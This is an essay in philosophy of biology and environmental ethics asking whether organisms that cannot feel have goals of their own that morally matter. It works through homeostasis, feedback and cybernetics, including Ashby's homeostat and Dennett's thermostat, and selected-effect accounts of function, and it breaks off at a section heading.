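# Do an organism's goals matter to it? Homeostasis, natural selection and moral status

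## The argument and the terms it uses

A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* swims towards sugar. It cannot steer, so it swims in short straight runs broken by random turns, and it turns less often while the sugar concentration around it is rising. Runs that happen to go the right way therefore last longer, and over many runs the bacterium gets closer to the sugar. A thermostat holds a room at 20°C by switching the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer. Both are goal-directed systems, meaning that each tends to reach or hold a certain state from many starting points and despite disturbances. If the bacterium is moved elsewhere in the dish, it will still tend to end up near the sugar, and if someone opens a window, the thermostat will bring the room back to 20°C.

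Most people nonetheless see a difference between a bacterium and a thermostat. The bacterium will starve without food. If the thermostat fails to warm a room, the people in it get cold, but the thermostat loses nothing. Only the bacterium seems to have something at stake. Some philosophers have tried to turn this impression into an argument. They argue that living things, including those that feel nothing, have goals of their own, that events can go well or badly for them, and that people may therefore owe them some consideration. Those who accept this conclusion for all living things hold a view in environmental ethics called biocentrism. Their main opponents, the sentientists, reserve moral consideration for beings that can feel.

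### The five steps

Authors word the argument differently and few of them state every step. Spelled out in full it runs as follows.

1. Organisms are goal-directed.
2. Facts about the organism, and not an observer's choice, fix what its goals are, and the goals are its own.
3. So things can be good or bad for the organism.
4. So its goals matter to it.
5. So moral agents (beings, such as adult humans, who can act on moral reasons) must take those goals into account.

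The usual contrast is with a thermostat, which meets the first step about as well as the bacterium does. Anyone who accepts the argument for bacteria but thinks we owe thermostats nothing therefore has to find a later step that the thermostat fails.

Environmental ethicists have worked mostly on the first three steps. Moosavi names these steps in the title of her paper, *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, and reduces them to the inference that living organisms have a good of their own because they are goal-directed, functionally organized systems. A tree's roots have the function of taking up water and nutrients, and a fungus's spores have the function of landing on soil and growing into new individuals. Whatever gives such parts suitable conditions to work in is good for the organism, and whatever frustrates their work is bad for it. This is why watering a tree benefits it and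 pouring acid on a fungus harms it. Moosavi treats a good of one's own as at best a necessary condition for counting morally, so a person could accept the first three steps and still reject the fifth.

### From Aristotle's ends to teleonomy

The thought behind the first two steps is much older than environmental ethics. Aristotle held that a living thing has its end, or *telos*, within itself. An acorn grows towards the form of an oak because that is its nature, whereas a bed gets its purpose from a carpenter. He remarked in the *Physics* that a human being comes from a human being, but a bed does not come from a bed. Woodford (2016) points out in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* that Aristotle also took human planning and intention to be instances of a purposiveness found throughout the living world. Natural theologians such as William Paley, writing in 1802, put the source of purpose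 outside the organism, holding that the eye is for seeing because God made it for seeing. Darwin's theory of natural selection (1859) explained the same fit between part and use without a designer. Individuals differ, some differences help their bearers leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit them, so useful parts accumulate over many generations. The theory left open whether organisms still have purposes without a designer or only appear to.

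Many biologists of the early and middle twentieth century avoided the question by not using the language of goals. They would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, rather than that it came ashore to lay them. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh thought this caution rested on a confusion, and in 1958 he coined the word "teleonomy" for the end-directedness of organisms. The word allowed biologists to say that a process is directed at an end without implying that the future end caused it. (Woodford credits the term to a 1961 article by the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, but Pittendrigh used it first.) Mayr later narrowed the term to systems that run on a program of coded information, which in an organism is the genetic program. His best-known example was a warbler that set off south from his place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. On Mayr's account, the warbler migrates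 because ancestors with the same heritable behaviour reproduced successfully, so the explanation doesn't require the bird to have any goal, even that of reproducing.

### What "non-arbitrary" means

Mayr's treatment of the warbler reflects one of three Darwinian positions that Woodford distinguishes. Woodford reads Mayr as an error theorist, someone who holds that organisms have no purposes and that talk of purposes misrepresents them. A methodological teleologist agrees that such talk is not strictly true but finds it useful or even necessary to treat organisms "as if" they had purposes. This position goes back to Kant, and its modern defenders often describe purposes as shorthand for a causal story too long to tell each time. A Darwinian realist holds that organisms really do have goals and that natural selection explains how they can. The second step needs realism of some kind, since on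 the "as if" view the goal belongs to an observer's description of the organism.

Woodford thinks that the "as if" view is probably dominant in the philosophy of biology. Moosavi, by contrast, reports that many philosophers of biology regard functions and purposes as indispensable to biological explanation and have worked out several scientifically respectable accounts of them. The two reports conflict less than they seem to, because a person can find talk of functions and purposes indispensable and still doubt that it is literally true.

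Writers in this debate usually use the word "non-arbitrary" for what the second step requires, and they mean something narrower than its ordinary sense. A claim about what is good for an organism is non-arbitrary when facts about the organism make it true or false. The claim that water is good for a tree meets this condition, because the tree's roots take up water and the tree withers without it. If one person says it is good for a stone to stay dry and another says it is good for the stone to get wet, both claims are arbitrary, because nothing about the stone supports either of them. Calling a good non-arbitrary does not imply that it is important or that anybody has a duty to promote it.

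The last clause of the second step requires that the goals be the organism's own, because a goal can be non-arbitrary and still derive from the ends of something else. A chef's knife has a curved blade so that it can rock on the board and a sharp edge so that it can make fine cuts, and it is not arbitrary to say that blunting the edge makes the knife work worse. But the knife is for cutting only because people wanted something to cut with. Its purpose is a derivative end, one that a thing has only because it serves the ends of something else.

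John Basl, the philosopher whose version of the argument Moosavi examines most closely, builds both demands into his tests for any theory of the interests of organisms that cannot feel:

- The theory must specify those interests objectively, without reading human attitudes into the organism.
- The goods it specifies must not reduce to the interests of human beings or of other organisms.
- It must explain why the goods are good *for* the organism in question, and not simply good.

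The last of these is easy to overlook. A person might believe, perhaps rightly, that it is good that the world contains old oaks, without claiming anything about what is good for an oak.

### Two grounds for the first two steps

Biocentrists have offered two different kinds of fact to meet these demands, often both in the same paragraph. One is homeostasis, by which an organism keeps internal conditions, such as temperature or blood sugar, within the range it needs to live. The philosopher Jay Kantor argued in 1980 that plants have "self-regulating and homeostatic functions", which preserve the organism's integrity and enable it to do well. Two years earlier, Kenneth Goodpaster had similarly appealed to the tendency of plants to maintain and heal themselves. On this view, the bacterium's goals are the states that its own present activity tends to secure.

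The other ground is natural selection. Basl defines an organism's ends by what selection favoured among its ancestors. On this view, reaching the sugar is one of the bacterium's ends because, in its lineage, individuals that reached food left more descendants than those that did not. The end does not depend on what the bacterium is doing now, so one too damaged to swim would still have it.

The two grounds, homeostasis and natural selection, usually yield the same list of goals, because organisms that kept their internal conditions steady generally survived to reproduce. But they are different claims. A physiologist could establish that a cell regulates itself by studying that cell in a dish, while a claim about selection concerns a long line of ancestors, most of which left no trace. An organism assembled in a laboratory might regulate itself and have no ancestors. Selection also favours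 whatever increases reproduction, including traits that shorten an animal's life. An objection that defeats one ground may therefore not affect the other, and a defender who switches between them without saying so can appear to have answered an objection when they have only changed the subject.

### Having an interest and taking one

The third step is the claim that things can be good or bad for an organism even if it has no wants. Many readers find this contradictory, or at best figurative. Biocentrists reply by distinguishing two uses of the word "interest". An organism *takes* an interest in something if it wants it or cares about it, which requires a mind. It *has* an interest in something as long as the thing can benefit or harm it, and having an interest in this sense is the same as having a good of its own. A maple can therefore have an interest in sunlight without having any attitude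 to it.

Gary Varner, a philosopher who defended the interests of plants, argued that even a human being can have an interest in something without taking an interest in it. A nineteenth-century sailor on a long voyage needed vitamin C to avoid scurvy, but he could not have wanted it, because nobody yet knew it existed. Vitamin C was still in his interest, and Varner calls interests of this kind biological. The example establishes his point for people, but it leaves open whether something that takes no interest in anything can have interests, because the sailor, unlike a maple, wanted to stay well.

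Other writers use these words differently. Paul Taylor, whose *Respect for Nature* (1986) describes each organism as a "teleological (goal-directed) centre of life", reserves "having interests" for beings that take an interest in things. He denies that trees have interests but says they have "a good of their own", so he and a biocentrist who says that trees do have interests may disagree only about the word.

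The fourth step moves from what is good for an organism to what matters *to* it, but people ordinarily use "matters to" for both. Vitamin C mattered to the sailor because he would sicken without it, but he did not care about it as he cared about his wages or his family. If "matters to" means only "is good for", the fourth step repeats the third. If it means that the organism cares, the step requires a mind, and few people would claim one for a bacterium. Philosophers who defend the step for simple organisms are looking for a sense between these two, in which the organism itself registers how it is faring and acts on that. Their work belongs more to the philosophy of mind than to environmental ethics, and many biocentrists go straight from the third step to the fifth.

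### Counting at all and counting for much

The fifth step is about moral considerability, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes as extremely ambiguous. Some philosophers use it as another name for moral status, which they take to come in degrees, and others do not. The encyclopedia's account of moral status helps explain what the fifth step claims. An animal has moral status if its suffering is at least somewhat morally bad for the animal's own sake, whatever the consequences for anyone else, and if a person who unjustifiably acts against its interests wrongs the animal. Someone who smashes a neighbour's thermostat also does wrong, but wrongs the neighbour, not the thermostat. To say that a bacterium or a tree is morally considerable is to say that people must take its interests into account for its own sake, as they must with the animal.

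How much those interests weigh is a separate matter. Goodpaster drew the distinction in "On Being Morally Considerable" (1978), the source of much of the later debate. He asked what a thing must be like to deserve any moral consideration at all, and separated this from what he called moral significance, which concerns how the claims of different beings compare when they conflict. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Theories of Moral Considerability* (2022) uses eating meat as an example. Even if it were certain that animals deserve moral consideration because they are sentient, it would not follow that eating them is wrong. That also depends on whether animals have rights, or on how their interests weigh against those of everything else that deserves consideration.

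The same holds, with more force, at the bottom of the scale. Given Goodpaster's distinction, someone can accept the fifth step without being troubled that a course of antibiotics kills bacteria in enormous numbers. A biocentrist can hold that each bacterium is morally considerable, that its death is bad for it and that this is a reason against killing it, but also that these reasons are so slight that a sore throat outweighs all of them together.

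## Homeostasis and what feedback shows

Kantor and Goodpaster pointed to the way plants regulate and repair themselves to argue that plants have interests. By then, physiologists had studied self-regulation in animals for over a century, and engineers had built simple forms of it into steam engines and heating systems. The mechanism in all these cases is feedback. Feedback explains well how organisms are goal-directed, which is the first step of the argument. It gives much less support to the second step, that the goals are the organism's own, because it works the same way in machines.

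### From Bernard to Ashby

Fernández, Maldonado and Gershenson (2013), in *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis*, name the French physiologist Claude Bernard as probably the first to recognise, in 1859, that life depends on a nearly constant internal environment. The American physiologist Walter Cannon later called this constancy "homeostasis", from Greek words for "similar" and "standing still", and popularised the idea in *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932). "Standing still" is a little misleading, because a body keeps its temperature steady only by changing other things, such as sweating, breathing and blood flow through the skin.

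The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted a definition of adaptive behaviour that did not depend on what an experimenter thinks an animal ought to do. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) starts from the fact that some changes kill an animal and others do not. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one has little effect on him, but a drop in his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 soon kills him. Ashby called variables "essential" if they are closely tied to survival and to one another. When a rat's pulse stops, for example, its breathing soon stops too, its body cools to room temperature and bacteria multiply in its tissues. An animal survives as long as its essential variables stay within their limits, and Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps them there.

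One can find the essential variables of a species by starting its members in many different states and watching what happens. Some large disturbances fade, while others grow until the animal has turned into something very different. Ashby conceded that no sharp line divides essential variables from the rest, and he asked only for a rough order of importance. A rough order is enough to make the limits non-arbitrary, because observers don't choose the blood pressure at which a person dies.

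Ashby counted behaviour as part of homeostasis, along with processes inside the body. He pointed out that a thirsty fish only has to swallow, while a thirsty antelope has to search, travel and find a way down to the river. Both are regulating the water in their blood, and he saw no difference in principle between them. On this view, *E. coli*'s swimming towards sugar is part of homeostasis, just as the chemistry inside the cell is.

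### One loop in the body

Blood sugar regulation shows the parts of such a loop. After a bowl of rice, glucose passes from the gut into the blood. Certain cells in the pancreas act as the sensor, because they take in and burn more glucose when there is more of it in the blood. They also carry out the comparison, releasing little insulin at ordinary fasting levels and steeply more as glucose rises above them. The insulin makes the correction by causing the liver and muscles to take glucose out of the blood. As the concentration falls, the pancreas releases less insulin, so the correction weakens.

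Engineers call it negative feedback when a deviation sets off a change that opposes the deviation, and positive feedback when the change adds to it. Ashby observed that a thermostat with one component fitted backwards will usually produce positive feedback, heating a bath that is already too hot.

Other mechanisms protect the lower limit. By Ashby's figures, the tissues begin to starve when glucose falls below about 0.06 per cent of the blood. The correction starts before that, at about 0.07 per cent. The adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores back into glucose, and the animal gets hungry. Physiologists now think glucagon, another hormone from the pancreas, plays the larger part. No part of the body needs a record of the correct concentration, because the "set point" is the level at which the opposing processes balance.

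### A heated room

A heated room makes the same kind of loop easy to calculate. A household thermostat usually switches the heater fully on or off, and the temperature wavers slightly as a result. The arithmetic is simpler for a heater that can run at any strength and gives out more heat the further the room is below the set temperature. If T is the temperature of the room, it changes at the rate

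dT/dt = −k(T − T_out) + g(T_set − T)

The first term is the heat that the room loses to the outside, and the second is the heater's correction. Let k be 0.1 per hour, so that with the heater off, a room ten degrees warmer than the air outside cools at one degree an hour. Let g be 0.4 per hour, so that the heater adds 0.4 degrees an hour for every degree of shortfall, and let T_set be 20°C. The room settles where the two terms cancel:

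T = (k × T_out + g × T_set) / (k + g)

When it is 5°C outside, this comes to (0.5 + 8) / 0.5, or 17°C. At that temperature the room loses 1.2 degrees an hour, and the heater, with a shortfall of three degrees, adds 1.2. When it is 0°C outside, the room settles at 16°C. A five-degree drop outside therefore lowers the room's temperature by one degree, whereas an unheated room would eventually cool by all five. The room never reaches 20°C because this heater runs only when there is a shortfall. A stronger heater narrows the gap but doesn't close it. With g at 0.9, the room settles at 18.5°C when it is 5°C outside.

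Suppose someone opens a window on the 5°C day and shuts it once the room has cooled to 12°C. The room then warms towards 17°C, at 2.5 degrees an hour at first and then more slowly, with the gap halving about every 83 minutes. If guests have instead warmed the room to 19°C, it cools towards the same temperature after they leave.

A warm-blooded body fits the same equation with one addition, a constant m for the heat that the body makes at rest:

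dT/dt = m − k(T − T_out) + g(T_set − T)

If m is one degree an hour, k is again 0.1 and the set point is 37°C, the resting heat equals the loss in air at 27°C, and the body needs no correction. If g is 1.9 and the body moves into air at 7°C, its temperature settles at 36°C. These figures are only illustrative. No real body follows the equation exactly, because shivering has an upper limit and an animal that raises its fur changes k itself. But in real bodies, too, the loss depends on the surroundings and the correction depends on the error.

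The heated room's equation can be rewritten as dT/dt = −(k + g)(T − T*), where T* is the temperature at which the room settles. The same equation describes a cold stone warming up in air at temperature T*. While the outdoor temperature stays constant, a temperature record alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a room under feedback from a stone that regulates nothing. To detect the feedback, one has to intervene, for instance by cutting the heater's wire, or wait for the outdoor temperature to change and see how little the room's temperature changes with it.

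### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that feedback could give the idea of purpose a respectable scientific meaning. Rosenblueth had worked closely with Cannon. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. It became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

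Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow classified behaviour by what an observer can detect from outside. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, so a thrown stone is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a goal, and teleological if it is also guided by the object's error, the difference between its present state and the final state. Many machines do not behave teleologically. A clock runs in an orderly way but towards no final condition, and a gun serves the purposes of whoever fires it but can just as well be fired at random. The behaviour of a torpedo that steers by signals from its target is teleological, as is that of an amoeba following the source of a stimulus. They also compared a machine that overcorrects with a patient whose cerebellum is damaged. When the patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and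 more widely until the water spills.

An old objection to purposes was that they would require a future event to cause a present one. This account removed that objection, because the torpedo turns in response to the error it detects at that moment.

But the definition leaves room for an observer's choice, since it refers to a final state "interpreted as the purpose". Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that this was vague. They replied that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, because a person who reaches for a glass selects the goal and the muscle movements follow. That may be true of people, but it doesn't settle whether an amoeba's purpose is a fact about the amoeba or an observer's interpretation.

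The definition also requires signals from the goal, and sometimes the goal is missing. *Design for a Brain* retells an experiment in which the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan gave ducklings their usual bath tin without water. They squatted in it and made washing motions for about ten minutes. On the third morning, they walked up to the dry tin and left. Ashby told the story to show that feedback was at work, though slowly. But the ducklings already seemed to be trying to wash on the first morning, with no water to guide them.

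Later philosophers preferred two tests that do not involve signals. A system shows persistence if it returns to its course after a disturbance, and plasticity if it can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes. The psychologist William McDougall had already described this kind of behaviour as the mark of living things. He wrote that a billiard ball stays where it comes to rest, whereas a guinea pig taken from its hole runs back, going round any obstacle until it arrives or is exhausted. Ashby replied that the guinea pig was an especially clear example of stability, which machines also have.

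### The homeostat

Ashby then built a machine that could reach stability on its own. The homeostat (1948) had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the other three a current that depended on the angle of its magnet, and these currents turned the other magnets. The strength and direction of the connections determined whether the magnets settled in their central positions or swung further and further out.

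Ashby used four stepping switches to set those connections. Each switch had 25 positions, which allowed 390,625 combinations, and he took the values from a table of random numbers. When a magnet swung more than about 45 degrees from the centre, its unit's switch stepped through new settings until the magnet came back.

In one test the operator reversed a connection, so that a correction pushed the magnet further out. The switch moved once and the magnet returned. After a second reversal, three settings failed before a fourth one held. In another test the operator tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which nobody had considered when the machine was built. The machine became unstable, then switched settings until it reached some that worked with the fibre in place. Those settings failed once the operator removed the fibre. Ashby remarked that an ordinary automatic pilot wired backwards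 would keep rolling the aeroplane the wrong way to the very end, whereas a homeostat would try other connections. He called systems like the homeostat "ultrastable".

Nobody chose the settings that the homeostat ended up with, which weakens the claim that machines differ from organisms because a machine can correct itself only in ways its designer specified. But Ashby did choose the 45-degree limit, and a magnet that swung past it did the machine no harm. The magnets' angles represented an animal's essential variables, but the machine's survival did not depend on them.

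### A marble, a thermostat and a bacterium

A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and if someone nudges it, it rolls back. It passes simple versions of both tests, persistence and plasticity, yet few people would say that it has a goal. Ashby thought that the behaviour of any stable system could be described as goal-seeking, with no metaphysics implied. This included the pendulum, which a medieval scientist would have said "seeks the centre". If so, a system only has to be stable to qualify as goal-seeking. Fernández and colleagues credit him with a parallel point, that almost anything that settles into some state counts as "self-organizing" if we decide to call that state organized.

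Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the marble as passive, because its energy comes from whoever lifted or pushed it. This gives the right answer, but energy seems a strange thing for purpose to depend on. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch wrote in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* that energy was irrelevant to these closed circuits, which carried information. The philosopher Ernest Nagel offered a better reason to exclude the marble. He required the disturbance and the correction to be independent, meaning that the laws of nature alone do not tie them together. In the bowl, gravity and the slope fix the restoring force as soon as the marble has moved. In a heated room, a cold draught turns on the heater only because somebody wired a sensor to it, and the wire can be cut while the draught continues.

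The thermostat and the bacterium both pass this stricter test. *E. coli* has receptors for sugar on its surface and compares the current concentration with the level a few seconds earlier. Chemical signals inside the cell carry the result to the parts that make it swim and turn. A mutation can break the link between receptor and swimming while leaving the cell able to swim. In *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function*, van Hateren (2017) therefore treats most such responses as conventional control circuits, similar to those engineers use.

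So feedback distinguishes the bacterium and the thermostat from the marble, as the first step of the argument requires, but it is less good at identifying the goal. If someone holds a candle to a thermostat, the heating goes off and the room gets cold. The device has kept its sensor warm, and nothing in the feedback loop settles whether its goal was the temperature of the sensor or that of the room. The same is true of the bacterium. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food, because they act on the same receptors as sugars that it can. The feedback is the same whether we say that the bacterium has made a mistake or that its goal was only ever to have those receptors occupied.

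### Dennett's thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and was willing to describe a thermostat in terms of beliefs and desires. *Intentional Systems* (1971) defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs, desires and similar states to it. *True Believers* (1981) argues that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. A lectern doesn't qualify, because saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there predicts nothing that we didn't already know.

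Dennett, "going along with the gag", allowed the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. It can believe that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and it can want the room warmer. But it has too little connection with the world for these states to be about anything in particular. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different inputs and outputs, without any internal change. Dennett then imagined giving it eyes to see people shivering, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do and makes it more natural to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. He saw "no magic moment" at which real belief begins,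 only differences of degree, though very large ones.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wanted a stricter condition. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he pointed out that an animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and that no single physiological mechanism covers just those cases. Describing them all as food-seeking therefore captures something they have in common that a mechanical description misses. One mechanism covers everything an ordinary thermostat does, so talking about what it wants adds nothing.

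Both proposals concern when it makes sense to speak of beliefs and desires, and neither explains why the bacterium seems to have something at stake. In how richly it is connected with the world, a bacterium is closer to the simple thermostat than to the improved one, which can use information about geography and buy fuel. But the improved thermostat has no more at stake in a cold room than the simple one. So the richness of these connections does not explain why bacteria seem to differ from thermostats in this respect.

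### What makes a set point right

*Design for a Brain* includes a recording of a heated bath whose temperature followed the control setting each time someone changed it. A thermostat will hold 12°C or 30°C as readily as 20°C, and if 12°C is the wrong temperature, it is wrong for the people in the room rather than for the thermostat.

A body's set points can change. At the start of a fever, the set point for temperature rises, and a person at a normal 37°C shivers until their temperature reaches 39°C. In people with long-standing high blood pressure, the reflex that steadies the pressure adjusts to the higher level and then keeps it there, even though that level raises the risk of stroke. When doctors say the pressure is too high, they mean it is too high for the patient. The feedback loop alone doesn't support that judgement, because a loop can correct errors equally well whether the level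 it maintains is harmful or healthy.

The philosopher Hans Jonas objected to cybernetics on related grounds in the 1950s, arguing that a target-seeking torpedo serves a purpose without having one. According to Sachs's *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), Jonas concluded more broadly that cybernetics had failed as a scientific theory of purpose. In *Organisms as Agents* (2025), Nahas traces the problem to what he calls an artifact model, which explains organisms' purposiveness by analogy with things whose purposes come from outside them.

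The fact that an organism can die does not by itself seem to supply what the feedback loop lacks, because nonliving things also stop existing beyond certain limits. Pavlov, in a passage that Ashby quotes, observed that even a stone exists only while its internal forces balance those acting on it from outside. An organism dies if its essential variables leave their range, and although no setting of the dial destroys a thermostat, enough heat will melt its solder. Ashby's method of finding essential variables would pick out the temperature of the solder, yet hardly anyone would conclude that melting is bad for the thermostat.

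We therefore need a theory to explain why leaving the range is a failure for an organism but only a change for a stone. One candidate starts from an organism's regulation of the conditions its own existence depends on. An ordinary thermostat, by contrast, does nothing to keep its own solder cool, though robots that maintain their own batteries are a harder case. The other candidate is natural selection. On that view, a set point is wrong when it departs from what selection favoured among the organism's ancestors.

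## Natural selection as a source of purposes

The feedback inside an *E. coli* cell does not settle whether the bacterium has made a mistake when it swims towards a chemical it cannot eat, but its ancestry might. If the bacterium has its receptors because they led its ancestors to food, a cell that follows them to something useless has made a mistake. Similarly, animals have the reflex that steadies blood pressure because it kept their ancestors' pressure at levels that suited them, so a reflex that now holds a patient's pressure dangerously high no longer serves its purpose.

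On the selected-effect account of function, a trait's function is the effect for which past selection preserved it. Biocentrists use this account to determine what an organism's goals are. Most objections to this use concern the further claim that reaching those goals is good for the organism.

### Wright's two conditions

The account grew out of an article that the philosopher Larry Wright published in 1973. Wright wanted one definition that would cover both the parts of organisms and the parts of artifacts. McShane (2019), in *Against etiological function accounts of interests*, sets it out in two parts. The function of X is Z if:

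- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z results from X's being there.

A watch has a sweeping second hand because the hand makes seconds easier to read, and the designer put it there for that reason. An animal has a heart because hearts pump blood, and natural selection favoured animals whose hearts did so. The word "because" covers both the designer's choice and natural selection. Philosophers call a definition of purpose etiological if it refers to what caused a thing to be there.

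The second condition deals with cases such as oxygen in the blood. Oxygen is there because it combines with haemoglobin, but its function is to release energy from food. The release of energy results from the oxygen being in the blood, whereas combining with haemoglobin is how it gets there.

Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, wrote that Wright's article had changed the direction of the debate, and that much of the later literature refined his idea even where the writers denied doing so. Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) insisted that her analysis had nothing in common with Wright's, since his "because" did not refer to the past. Wright had said that "X is there because it does Z" does not mean that earlier things like X did Z. Millikan objected that he never explained how one thing being true now could cause another to be true now.

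Ruth Millikan defines a thing's function by its history. Roughly, a thing has F as its "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, they did F partly because of the features that were copied, and it exists because they did F. The function of a bodily organ is therefore what the organ did in ancestors that helped to spread the genes for it. Karen Neander defended a similar definition for biology, in which the function of a part is whatever parts of its type did that made ancestors fitter and so caused selection to favour the genes for that type of part.

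Critics objected that William Harvey discovered what the heart is for in the seventeenth century, when nobody knew about natural selection. Millikan replied that she was offering a theory of what functions are, not describing what people have in mind when they use the word "function". People could likewise recognise water before chemists identified it as H₂O. Neander did analyse a concept, but she took it to be the one modern biologists use, and Harvey's ignorance of selection is not evidence about their concept.

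### Pumping and thumping

With every beat, a heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Ancestral hearts helped their owners survive by pumping blood, not by making a sound. The selected-effect account therefore classifies pumping as the heart's function and the sound as a side effect, even though doctors find the sound useful.

The account also allows for malfunction. A badly diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function, because the disease has not changed how animals came to have hearts. Millikan thought that rival accounts failed on this point. Resemblance to things that work is not necessary for having their function, since a broken can opener is still a can opener, and it is not sufficient, since a piece of driftwood shaped like an oar is not an oar. Defining a function by what things of a kind usually do does not help either, because, as she pointed out,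 the typical mating display may attract no mate.

Millikan had another argument for looking at history. Suppose we say that a mouse's behaviour has the purpose of escape because the mouse is disposed to get away from cats. It has no such disposition under water, without oxygen, or just after swallowing cyanide, so we have to add "under normal conditions". If "normal" means the conditions in which the mouse works properly, the definition is circular. If it means the average conditions for mice, then throwing every mouse but one into outer space would change what counted as normal for the one left behind. Millikan concluded that we can say what is normal for a mouse only by referring to the conditions in which such dispositions helped earlier mice to survive.

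In 1975, Robert Cummins proposed an account of function that doesn't depend on a part's history. On his view, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of a larger system. To explain how the body supplies its tissues with oxygen, for example, a physiologist works out what the lungs, heart and vessels each contribute. The heart contributes by pumping blood, so pumping is its function relative to that capacity. The sound the heart makes also has a function, relative to the body's capacity to reveal a faulty valve to a doctor.

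Having a function in this sense does not mean that a part is supposed to do anything. Cummins held that a thing can function as a pump only if it is able to pump, so a heart that can no longer pump has lost that function. Millikan noted that Cummins's definition arguably gives clouds the function of making rain, within the cycle that keeps soil moist, although clouds have no purpose. This is not a defect if the aim is to explain how systems work, as Cummins's was, but it makes his functions a poor guide to what is good for anything. McShane's example is xylem, the tissue that carries water up a tree. Xylem also helps an economy make woodworkers rich, and Cummins's account does not rank one contribution above the other. If a tree's good consisted in its parts performing their functions in this sense, enriching woodworkers would be good for the tree.

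### From functions to interests

The selected-effect account suited biocentrists because it assigns functions to trees but not to rocks, without requiring a divine designer or a mind in the tree. In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, Basl credits Varner as the first to use the account to explain how organisms that cannot feel can have interests.

Varner's definition, in *In Nature's Interests?* (1998), follows Wright's closely. An organism has a biological interest in its organs and subsystems fulfilling their biological functions. An effect of having an organ is that organ's function if the organism has the organ because the effect was adaptive for its ancestors. The sailor's need for vitamin C is an interest in this sense. His body uses the vitamin to make collagen, which holds tissues together, and without the vitamin his gums and blood vessels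 cannot fulfill their functions.

Basl's definition, from 2019, does not mention functions, because he wants to avoid the dispute about what the word means. As Moosavi reports it, the definition has two parts:

- Something is good for an organism that cannot feel exactly when it promotes one of the organism's ends, and bad for it exactly when it frustrates one.
- The organism has a certain end exactly when selection among individual organisms in its ancestral population favoured that end.

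Because Basl's definition refers to individual organisms, it excludes ends that belong only to their parts. Some house mice carry a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype, which a male passes to about nine-tenths of his offspring instead of the usual half. It spreads even though males with two copies are sterile or die before birth. Selection among genes favoured this biased transmission, so by this definition spreading the t haplotype is not one of the mouse's ends.

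Both philosophers call the result non-arbitrary because it depends on the organism's ancestry and not on anyone's attitudes. Basl and his frequent co-author, the philosopher Ronald Sandler, use the example of acid rain that strips a sugar maple of its leaves in late summer. They explain that maples have leaves because leaves fed earlier maples, and the rain harms the tree by stopping its leaves from doing the same. The harm can't depend on the maple disliking the loss, since it has no likes or dislikes. If the loss were bad only because people enjoy autumn colour, the harm would be to them and not to the tree.

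Varner believed the definition also excluded machines, because natural selection did not produce them. Basl thinks a designer's choices can give a thing ends just as natural selection can. He accepts that artifacts therefore have interests too, though he considers those interests morally unimportant.

### The stick and the hose

Several philosophers have tried to find things that meet Wright's two conditions for having a function but obviously have no function. Bedau (1991), in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?*, described a stick that floats down a river until it brushes against a rock. The water flowing round the stick forms a backwash that pins it there. The stick is there because it creates the backwash, and the backwash results from the stick's being there. This meets both conditions, but nobody would say that the stick is there in order to create a backwash.

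Christopher Boorse had made the same kind of objection in *Wright on functions* (1976). In his example, a scientist connects a laser to a supply of chlorine with a rubber hose. He notices a break in the hose, but before he can mend it, he breathes in the escaping gas and passes out. The break remains because it releases gas, so by Wright's definition, the break's function is to release gas.

Basl and Sandler reply that "there because" can refer to why a thing came to exist or why it continues to exist. The leak explains why nobody has mended the hose, but not why it broke. They argue that only the first kind of explanation gives a thing a purpose. Their example is a flower that makes nectar because nectar attracted pollinators to its ancestors. Suppose a new predator arrives that stops the flowers producing pollen, eats the nectar, and kills any flower that has none. The flowers with nectar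 now survive because they feed the predator, but feeding it is not the nectar's purpose.

This seems right for the flowers that are alive when the predator arrives. But if the survivors reproduce, perhaps by sending out runners, their offspring will exist partly because nectar fed the predator. After enough generations, feeding the predator would be the nectar's function. A defender of the selected-effect account can accept that, since functions change when selection changes. By contrast, the stick and the break in the hose are not copies of earlier sticks or breaks that did the same thing, so neither has a proper function on Millikan's definition. Both examples are much stronger objections to Wright's original wording than to the versions that Varner and Basl rely on.

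### Crystals that evolve

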